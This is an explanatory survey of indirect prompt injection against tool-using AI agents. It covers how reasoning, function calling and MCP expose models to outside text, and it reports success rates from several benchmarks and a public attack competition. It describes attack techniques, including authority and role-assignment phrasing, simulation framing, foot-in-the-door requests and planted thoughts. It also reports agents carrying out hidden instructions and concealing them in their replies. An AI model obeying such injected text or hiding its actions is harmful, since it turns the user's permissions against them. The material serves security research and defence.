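# Attacks on AI agents through their reasoning, tool calls and observations

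## How reasoning and tool-use techniques let outside text in

A large language model takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, the text that comes next. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it call tools and act on what they return. The tools may search the web, read a mailbox, query a database, run code or move money. Because an agent works with its user's accounts and permissions, a stranger who can get it to read their text may be able to use those permissions against the user.

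In most attacks of this kind, the attacker doesn't break into any system, but writes something where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a product review or a tool's documentation. The agent may then take an action its user didn't want, use a wrong value in an action the user did want, or accept a false statement as fact. Agents are vulnerable to this because of how developers build them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers and companies introduced several techniques for getting models to reason in writing, run code and call tools, and most of these techniques put more outside text in front of the model before it chooses its next step.

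### Reasoning, acting and writing code

Chain-of-thought prompting uses no tools. The usual practice was to show a model a few questions with their answers and then pose a new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each example, making it a triple of input, chain of thought and output. One example starts with five tennis balls, adds two cans of three, and calculates 5 + 6 = 11. Given eight such examples and a new problem, a large enough model writes out its own working and then an answer.

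The researchers also tried examples with the working placed after the answer, and accuracy dropped back to about the level of ordinary prompting. This suggests that the answer depends on the steps written before it, so anything that changes the steps can change the answer. (It doesn't follow that the steps are a full account of the computation. Wei and colleagues called that an open question.)

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes everything after the prompt. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, let in outside text by giving a model three commands for using Wikipedia: search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. The model writes a thought and a command, receives some text from Wikipedia, and repeats. Its input at each step is the question, a few sample runs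 and everything retrieved so far.

ReAct's benefit and its exposure both come from letting outside text into the model's reasoning. In a hand-labeled sample of failures, Yao and colleagues found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of plain chain of thought and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering, even though no one was attacking it. The researchers also counted it as an advantage that a person can correct an agent midway by editing its written thoughts, but an attacker able to edit those thoughts could misdirect the agent in the same way.

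Program-aided methods give part of the work to an interpreter, the software that runs a program. Models of that period often set a problem up correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives the model a question and some worked programs, has it write its steps as a Python program, and runs that program in the interpreter to get the answer. Asked how much Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each, the model writes code that sets the starting sum, number of bagels and price, then multiplies and subtracts. This helped most where the arithmetic was hard. When the researchers replaced a number in each school math problem with a random one of up to seven digits, chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL's fell from 72.0% to 61.2%.

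In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) did much the same for financial and other questions, and their set-up shows how outside text reaches the model. They flattened each table into a string of text, with bars between the cells, and joined it to the instruction, the accompanying prose and the question. The model read all of this before writing its program. For some problems, they also passed the program's result back to the model for more reasoning. For example, a program might compute that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model would then work out the time on the clock.

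### Structured tool calls

ReAct's commands were short lines of text in a format the researchers chose for the experiment. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which gave developers a standard way to have a model issue such commands. Willison's blog note *OpenAI* (2023) described it as effectively an implementation of ReAct.

OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes the current form of tool calling in five steps. The developer's application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which specifies a tool and its parameters. The application, not the model, runs the tool. It then sends the output back to the model and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. For a question about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the location, and the output might be a temperature of 25 degrees.

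Each tool has a schema, a formal description of its allowed parameters. OpenAI offers a useful strict mode that makes calls reliably conform to the schema, but this checks only their form. If a schema requires the amount to be a number and the account to be a string of characters, a transfer of the wrong amount to the wrong account will still pass.

Each tool also comes with a plain-language description, which the model relies on heavily. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and advises at least three or four sentences for each. Anthropic's software combines the tool definitions with the developer's own text to build a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). OpenAI likewise inserts function definitions into the system message. A tool description is therefore among the most authoritative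 text the model receives, regardless of who wrote it.

An agent's tools and their descriptions often come from someone other than its developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which outside servers offer both to an agent. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). Under the MCP specification, the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and receives a name, description and input schema for each. To call a tool, it sends the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the result as text, images, audio, links or structured data. The list of tools may change over time. Clients must treat a server's annotations, optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they trust the server, and a person should always be able to refuse a call.

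MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 announcement of its current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version removed sessions, so servers no longer track a conversation through the connection. A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier, which the model copies into a parameter of the next call. The design is sensible, but it means that models routinely copy values from one tool's output into another tool's input, which is the path that several attacks follow.

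### The loop as a formula

All these arrangements fit one description. Let T be the user's task and C the tool specification, meaning the names, descriptions and parameter schemas of the available tools. Let Hₜ be the history before step t, made up of earlier actions a and observations o:

Hₜ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

At step t the agent draws its next action from a policy π, a probability distribution over possible actions that depends on all three:

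aₜ ~ π( · | T, C, Hₜ ), where aₜ = (fₜ, vₜ)

Here fₜ is the chosen tool and vₜ its parameter values. The tool runs and returns an observation oₜ, and the pair (aₜ, oₜ) joins the history. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or hits a limit.

Yao and colleagues treat written thoughts as actions by enlarging the set of possible actions to include any piece of language. A thought has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it becomes part of the context for whatever follows. Generated code can also be treated as a tool call, in which the tool is an interpreter and the parameter value is an entire program.

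In this formula, changing C or any past observation changes the distribution from which the next action comes, so an outsider can influence the agent without changing the model. Unless the developer trims the history, an observation also affects later steps. For example, an email that the agent reads at step 1 still conditions its choices at step 5.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument about web-browsing agents, reduced the loop to four lines of pseudocode: observe the page; give the model the goal, the history and the observation; execute the action it returns; and add the observation and action to the history. They object that all the text on a page reaches the model just before it decides what to click or type. On a shopping page, this includes the seller's text, reviews, advertisements and recommendations.

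### One sequence, with labels

The formula keeps T, C and Hₜ apart, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a template combines the system instructions, the user's request and the tool outputs into this sequence. Special markers show where each message begins and which role it has, but nothing in the model's architecture separates one role from another.

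The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its open gpt-oss models shows how a tool's output enters the model's input. In its worked example about the weather in San Francisco, the sequence starts with a system message, a developer message with the instructions and tool definitions, and the user's question. The model's reasoning, the tool call and the tool's output follow, and then a marker that opens the model's next turn. The whole sequence goes back into the model. Developers normally drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but they should keep it during tool use, so reasoning that hostile text has already influenced remains in the model's input for the next step.

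OpenAI also ranks the roles by authority for when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. In principle this solves the problem, because a web page arrives under the tool role and the model should use the information in it without following any instructions it contains.

However, the model has to apply the ranking by prediction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. A language model can't offer that guarantee because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks there is a good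 chance that prompt injection will never be fully prevented, and describes models as "inherently confusable" deputies. In security jargon, a confused deputy is a privileged program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports experiments on how models internally represent the source of a text. It found that models infer the source largely from cues such as style and word choice, and that they tend to follow these cues when the official label conflicts with them. As a result, models give text that sounds like a user's some of a user's authority.

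Role labels do have some effect. Developers train models to respect them, and some models resist these attacks far better than others. Hofer and colleagues, for example, found GPT-5 much more robust than two small open models. A role label is best thought of as strong evidence about how to treat a passage, but other evidence in the passage can outweigh it.

### Who the attacker is

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone places instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. They noted that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Once an application retrieves documents, anyone who can write one of those documents can send instructions to the model. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4,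 and on their own test applications.

Their survey of delivery routes is still accurate. An attacker can leave text on a public web page, in a social media post or in a code repository and wait for a search to find it, or email it directly to the target. The user may also copy it from a website and paste it into a chat. The user may never see the text, since a page can contain text that is invisible on screen and an image can hide instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

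People often confuse indirect injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is typically the attacker, controls the prompt directly and wants the model to produce something its developer has prohibited. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, and the action it causes may be ordinary, such as sending an email or a payment. These actions break no content rule, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection when the only thing wrong with an action is that the user didn't ask for it.

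In the standard case, the attacker is a third party who can write to at least one source the agent will read, such as an inbox, a comment section or a shared file. The attacker can't change the system prompt, the user's request, the agent's code or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows the agent's full design, including its tools and prompt templates, on the principle that security should not rely on secrecy. They vary whether the attacker has the model's weights or can only query it, and whether the attacker knows the exact task the user will set.

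Researchers make different assumptions about whom an agent can trust. Piet and colleagues trust website owners and model providers, which is reasonable for a shopping agent but excludes dishonest tool suppliers. An attacker who runs an MCP server can write both tool descriptions and observations. To plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on, an attacker needs still more access, because they must tamper with the model's training data or the examples in its prompt. Results against one of these attackers are weak evidence about the others.

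Piet and colleagues also distinguish two aims. An attacker who hijacks control flow gets the agent to do something outside the task, such as leaking private data. An attacker who manipulates the outcome keeps the task but changes its result, for example by getting the agent to buy a copy of a watch from a less reputable brand. They exclude ordinary misleading content, such as a batch of flattering reviews, because it could fool a person too. That limit is fair for a paper about flaws specific to AI, but it matters less to the user, because the agent may spend the same money whether it believes a false statement or obeys a false instruction.

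### The invoice example

Suppose the manager of a small firm asks an assistant to pay the invoice that a paper supplier emailed this morning. The assistant has a mail tool, a payee directory and a transfer tool with fields for recipient, amount and reference. If all goes well, it reads the email, finds an invoice for $1,240, looks up the supplier's account number in the directory, and makes the transfer. It writes a thought before each of these three actions and receives an observation after each.

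An outsider's text could matter at five places in this process.

| Place | In the formula | In the invoice task | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | C | The entries for the mail, directory and transfer tools | A third party's entry leads the agent to prefer that party's tool, or to use another tool differently |
| Reasoning | Thoughts in Hₜ | A note that the amount is clear and the payee comes next | The working takes a wrong turn, and later steps follow it |
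| Choice of action | fₜ | Looking up the payee | The agent does something else, such as forwarding the mailbox |
| Parameter values | vₜ | Recipient, amount, reference | The agent makes a transfer, as it should, to the wrong account |
| Facts observed | oₜ | The amount in the email, the account in the directory | A false account number arrives with no instruction attached |

Of the five, the standard attacker can write directly only into the observations. To change a tool description, an attacker must supply one of the tools, for instance by running an MCP server. The model produces the reasoning, the choice of action and the parameter values, so the standard attacker influences them through what the model reads. One email might affect all three, or it might change a single digit of the recipient's account number and leave the reasoning and the choice of action looking normal.

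The example also shows that telling the agent to ignore the email wouldn't solve the problem, because the manager wants the email to determine one parameter, the amount. But the email should not influence which tools the agent uses or, if the directory already lists the supplier, where the money goes. Role labels don't express this distinction, which is much finer than the one between trusted and untrusted messages.

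If the assistant writes code, its next action might be a short program that extracts the total from the invoice, looks up the payee and makes the transfer. A single action then contains several tool calls, and text from the email may end up inside the program. If the model writes the program before it reads the email, the email can still supply a wrong value, but it can't add a step.

### Counting successes

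The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker's goal was reached. Readers can interpret this figure only if they know what counted as success. In the invoice example, an evaluator could count every run in which the assistant announces that it will pay the attacker, or only those in which the money is transferred. Hofer and colleagues use the stricter kind of test. After each run in a simulated environment, a fixed check inspects the environment's state, for example whether an email was sent or money was transferred. A tool call that the model only describes doesn't count.

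A success rate per attempt can understate the risk when an attacker can try again, so Hofer and colleagues also report how often at least one of four independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 19% over four attempts (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 64% over twenty. A third measure, benign utility, is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when no attack is present. It belongs alongside the other two because an agent that can't complete a transfer for its own user will also resist attacks that request one, simply because it can't carry them out.

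## Instructions hidden in observations that redirect the next action

The standard attacker can write only into what an agent reads, and the most direct attack is to put an instruction there. If the agent obeys it, the next tool call serves the attacker instead of the user. Reported success rates for this attack range from zero to about 80%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, and much of it comes from differences in what each test counts.

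### From the email to the tool call

Suppose the assistant in the invoice example first uses the mail tool to fetch this morning's messages. The tool returns the supplier's invoice and an email from a stranger that looks like an advertisement. One sentence in that email is an instruction for the assistant to forward the firm's recent correspondence to an outside address.

The application adds these messages to the history and sends the whole sequence back to the model. In the notation used earlier, the stranger's sentence is now part of oₜ₋₁, the newest item in Hₜ, and the model chooses aₜ immediately after reading it. The manager asked the model to look up the supplier, but the stranger asked for a different action. The trained tendency to follow instructions that makes the model useful now inclines it toward both actions, and the role label is only evidence that the email deserves less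 weight.

If the model follows the hidden instruction, it writes an ordinary call to the mail tool with the stranger's address as the recipient. The call matches the schema, so the application runs it with the manager's permissions. The mail tool confirms that the messages were sent, and the application adds this confirmation to the history too. The assistant can then return to the invoice, pay it correctly and report the payment, so the manager sees nothing wrong.

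Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a similar example, noting that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it.

For the attack to work, the agent has to fetch the text, obey it and have a tool that can carry out its instructions. A success rate doesn't show which condition wasn't met, since the rate is zero both for an agent that never opens a stranger's email and for one that reads it but ignores the instructions.

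### Two benchmarks from 2024

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) is a set of 1,054 test cases in which a simulated tool returns a result containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent then makes a tool call with the attacker's target in it. Mentioning the target in a reply doesn't count. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports the main result, which is that GPT-4, working in a ReAct loop, followed the instruction in 24% of trials.

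This design tests a single decision in isolation. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *INFUSE* that single simulated tool calls leave out the repeated exchange between agent and environment in which real injections occur. InjecAgent also always puts the injected text in the first tool result, so it can't show what happens when an agent encounters the text later or never opens the poisoned source.

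AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published the same year, restored the loop in which an agent acts, observes the result and chooses its next action. Hofer and colleagues describe four simulated environments: an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging app Slack. Each keeps its state, so an early bank transfer changes the balance the agent sees later. The designers paired user tasks with attackers' tasks to make more than 900 combinations, and they put the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in the body of an email.

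The researchers also gave the agent each attacker's task on its own, as if its user had asked for it, to check whether the agent was able to complete it.

Hofer and colleagues tested newer models on 80 AgentDojo pairs, using GPT-5 to write and refine the injected text automatically. These attacks succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5. Comparing GPT-4's 24% with GPT-5's 5% probably understates how much resistance improved, because GPT-4 was tested with fixed text in a single style, while the text in this test was tuned to its target. Text tuned on the small open models also did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker who can't practice on the target model is at a disadvantage.

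### When the text arrives

Rashidi's own study, from May 2026, tested whether it matters how far into a task the agent reads the hostile text. It covers 460 trials, most of them on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The 20 scenarios are split evenly among five kinds of attack: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising someone's access rights and deleting data. In each scenario, the agent can complete the user's request by using three tools in sequence. Rashidi added the injected text to one tool's output and varied that tool's place in the sequence.

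The attack succeeded in 60% of trials when the text was in the first observation, 20% when it was in the second, 10% in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. Rashidi also counted how many trials reached the injected text, and these counts suggest that the success rate fell because fewer trials got that far, rather than because an agent becomes harder to divert once it is well into its task.

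| Poisoned observation | Followed | Resisted | Never reached | Success in all 20 trials | Success where reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(reached) × P(followed | reached)

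For the first observation this is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, and for the second it is 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20. If GPT-4o-mini had followed the text as often at the second observation as at the first, the rate would still have dropped to 0.35 × 0.67, or about 23%. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for roughly 37 points of the 40-point drop. In one scenario, the user asked about the week's meetings, and the agent opened the calendar and answered without consulting the contact list, which contained the text.

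The agent may be somewhat resistant to injected text at the third observation, where it followed the text in only two of the seven trials that reached it. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless observations give the agent an established context, which makes the injected text less influential, but acknowledges other explanations, such as a difference between the tasks that run long and those that don't. Seven trials are too few to settle this, since two more successful injections would have brought the third observation level with the second.

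The zeros at the fourth and fifth observations mean little, because no scenario needs more than three tools and the agent had usually finished by then. A bug also kept the injected text from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position, so it may have caused some of the never-reached cases.

An attacker therefore does best with a source that the agent must read to finish its task. In the four file scenarios, for example, the agent had to find a document and then open it, and text in the second observation succeeded in three. Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first observation, since 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. But that share depends on having run equal numbers of trials at each position, and Rashidi concedes that an attacker who knew about the filter would move the text to a later observation.

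No attack succeeded at any position on Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, but this zero also partly reflects requests where Haiku never saw the attack. With the first observation poisoned, it answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling a tool. In one of them, it described the user's meetings without opening the calendar. An agent that doesn't open the calendar avoids any instructions hidden there, but it can't reliably tell the user what the calendar contains.

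Haiku used a tool in the other 11 trials and never obeyed the injected text. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's rate of obeying it would rise toward 60% if it had to use its tools every time. These results are evidence against that prediction, although 11 trials are few enough that the true rate could still be about one in four.

Rashidi also varied the tone of the injected text. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, an appeal to the user's benefit in 11, a claim of authority and urgency in 12, and an attempt to assign the agent a new role in 15. The text reached GPT-4o-mini in 18 or 19 trials for each tone, so the differences come from how often the model followed it. Rashidi compared each tone only with the authoritative one and found no significant difference. The largest gap is between the plain request and the assigned role, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for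 it. Tone probably matters, but a filter that looks for commanding language would still miss the plain requests.

The action that a hidden instruction requests also seems to affect whether the agent follows it. GPT-4o-mini sent a financial report to a supposed regulator when its task was to find and summarize that report, but it never added a hidden recipient to a thank-you email. Sending the report looks like a continuation of the task, unlike adding the recipient. Rashidi didn't vary this factor separately, so this explanation is plausible but rests on only a few cases.

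Rashidi's paper contradicts itself about turn limits. Rashidi states in the abstract that capping the agent at three, five or seven turns made no difference. But an overview of the study's design lists a success rate of 10% at three turns and 65% at five and seven, with a note that the short limit blocks the attack. The detailed results support the abstract, with 12, 12 and 13 successes out of 20 at the three limits when the first observation was poisoned. That result is also plausible because an attack can succeed in two calls, one to read the text and one to act on it. The finding applies only to tasks this short.

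With 20 trials per position, the 95% confidence interval for the headline 60% runs from 39% to 78%. GPT-4o-mini is also now an old and weak model. Reporting exposure separately from obedience is more valuable than any of the percentages, because few other studies do it.

### A public competition

Humans attacked AI agents in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

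Of the 41 scenarios the organizers wrote, 18 involve ordinary tools, 15 involve coding, and 8 have the agent operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker controls the body of a marketing email. The attacker has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organizers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task so that they wouldn't stand out.

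In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed it. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second. The organizers required concealment because users tend to read the final reply and skip the long log of tool calls behind it.

This requirement lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate in the competition, at 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and only about 24% of its harmful actions came with a passing reply. Both agents therefore did what the attacker wanted more often than their scores suggest, and an action such as a fraudulent transfer still loses the user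 money even if the reply reveals it.

In other respects the attackers' task was easier than a real attack. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which tool call they needed. Someone sending a hostile email to a real company would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

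That seems too strong, because other features of the competition lowered the rates. Besides requiring concealment, the organizers divided successes by all attempts, including the roughly three-quarters that participants never submitted for judging. About 13% of submitted attacks succeeded. On the other hand, the organizers asked vendors to switch off their external filters, which would have stopped some attacks on a deployed product.

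They also turned off thinking, the extended reasoning that many models write before they answer or act, for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They did this to be fair to models without the feature, but many agents now run with it on. The only direct comparison comes from a later rerun of successful attacks, which worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without. This small difference on one model doesn't show how thinking would have affected the others.

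Attacks succeeded most often on tool-using agents (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). The coding scenarios drew on transcripts of real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that models had seen similar material in safety training. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Attack success rate correlated only weakly with a model's score on a hard science test, and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. A model's developer was a better predictor of how well it resisted attacks.

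The organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model that was easy to attack, never worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the exchange as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

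### Repeated attempts

A 0.5% success rate still poses a risk because an attacker can send more emails at almost no cost. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give the attacker about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The chance would pass 50% at 139 attempts and reach about 92% at 500.

Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly a small risk can grow. It greatly overestimates how many scenarios attackers broke in the Arena. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, an average of about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13 of the 37, or 35%. Uneven effort explains part of the gap, since participants chose which scenarios to attack. The rest is presumably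 because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

VentureBeat reported a similar pattern in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on and safeguards off, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after 24 attempts. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even with safeguards off.

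Attackers can learn from failed attempts, so a later attempt can have a better chance than the first, and they can reuse attacks that work. When the Arena's organizers reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, many failed the second time, but at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker could therefore practice privately on the target's model until an attack works, then use it on the real target with a roughly even chance of success, provided that the real situation resembles the practice one.

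The rate per attempt is a fair guide to the risk from a careless attacker who sends one untested text to many agents. The share of scenarios that someone eventually broke is more informative about a patient attacker with one target. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share was 70 times the rate per attempt.

### Longer tasks in a terminal

AgentDojo gives its agents separate tools for jobs such as sending email or making a payment. Many current agents, especially coding agents, instead type commands into a terminal and can do almost anything a computer's user can. INFUSE, a benchmark Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests such agents on 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. The agent works in an isolated environment and issues one command per turn.

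The researchers wrote 56 attacks, with aims that include stealing credentials, creating administrator accounts and installing unverified software. They hid the instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and the output of other commands, all of which a terminal agent reads as it works.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models without added defenses, covering 26,220 combinations of model, task and attack. A language model judged that 19.6% of the attacks succeeded on average, counting any run in which the injected text influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The average was 15.4% under automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a request to the attacker's server or a change to a protected file. By the judge's count, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

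These rates are based on one try per test case, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. The average is also weak evidence about today's best agents, because it mixes recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters.

In INFUSE, models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. The correlation disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues compared longer and shorter tasks within the same model. So the extra text an agent reads in a longer run can't fully explain the pattern, and some other difference between the models must account for at least part of it.

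No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent generally carried on without following or refusing the hidden instructions. A company that searched its logs for refusals would therefore miss nearly every attempted attack.

The benchmark also offers early evidence on defenses. On a subset of cases where attacks often succeeded, adding warnings to the agent's instructions cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but it also made the agents less useful for ordinary tasks, to a degree that varied by model. With separate safety classifiers designed for chat, the attack success rate was about 44%.

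### Figures from the developers

Developers now publish their own injection results, but they run different tests. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacks and an internal set of 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

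In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model matched or improved on Fable 5 in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing, and that it is Anthropic's most robust model yet on a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios built from competition attacks. The tests measure the whole product as users encounter it, including cases in which a safety filter blocks a request and the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Digital Applied (2026) took a numerical coding result for the earlier Fable 5 from Anthropic's card.

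OpenAI's recent figures come from an August 2026 update to the card for its GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. They predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Arena's rerun provides an outside measurement of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Test | Success rate | Share of what | Reported by |
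|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% | Attempts, most likely | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 2.09% | Attempts, most likely | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | 3.77% | Attempts | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | 3.32% | Attempts | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same | 2.94% | Attempts | TechRepublic |
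| Gemini 3 Pro | Rerun of successful Arena attacks | 16% | Collected attacks, one try each | Dziemian and colleagues |

Digital Applied doesn't specify the unit for the two Claude figures, but mentions 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is almost certainly a share of attempts, because even one success would be a larger share of scenarios unless the test had more than 240 of them.

The rows can't be used to rank the models because the tests differed. The Claude figures are for coding, the hardest setting to attack in the Arena, while OpenAI's figures average over several kinds of environment. Gemini 3 Pro faced only attacks that had already succeeded against another model or its own predecessor, which inflates its attack success rate. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. The same collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro is clearly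 more robust.

In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. It failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks. The two sets of attacks differ, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI has protected the model much better against its users than against the material it reads for them.

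Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on", because increasingly automated agents keep encountering new kinds of content.

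## Interference with the written reasoning

Agents usually write some reasoning between reading an observation and making the next tool call. A ReAct agent writes a short thought, while newer reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, may write thousands of tokens. In both cases, the model reads this reasoning along with the rest of its context before choosing an action, so an error in the reasoning can lead to a wrong action.

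If r is the reasoning that the agent writes at step t, the probability of an action is a sum over everything the agent might write:

P(aₜ | T, C, Hₜ) = Σᵣ P(r | T, C, Hₜ) × P(aₜ | T, C, Hₜ, r)

The first factor is the chance that the agent writes this reasoning, and the second is the chance that it then takes the action. In the invoice example, the assistant might write a note that it should forward the mailbox, and then either forward it or decide not to. If the second factor is close to 1, the agent has little protection once a bad plan is in its reasoning.

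### A harmless request before a harmful one

Social psychologists have found that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one afterwards. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking ReAct Agents*, tried this "foot-in-the-door" technique on agents. The attacker puts two requests in the text that the agent will read, one harmless and irrelevant, such as a simple sum, and one harmful.

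The researchers used the 510 InjecAgent cases in which a single action causes the harm, and tried eight harmless tools, including a calculator, a timer and a weather forecast. In some runs they also wrote a thought into the agent's record as if the agent had produced it. The standard attacker can't do this, but it let the researchers measure the second factor directly.

| What the agent received | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
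|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.3% | 70.5% | 57.5% | 9.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless and harmful requests (mean of eight tools) | 66.2% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Harmful request, with a planted thought naming it | 98.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 95.4% | 87.8% |
| Both requests, with a planted thought naming only the harmless one | 96.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Both requests, with a planted thought naming both | 99.2% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 97.1% |

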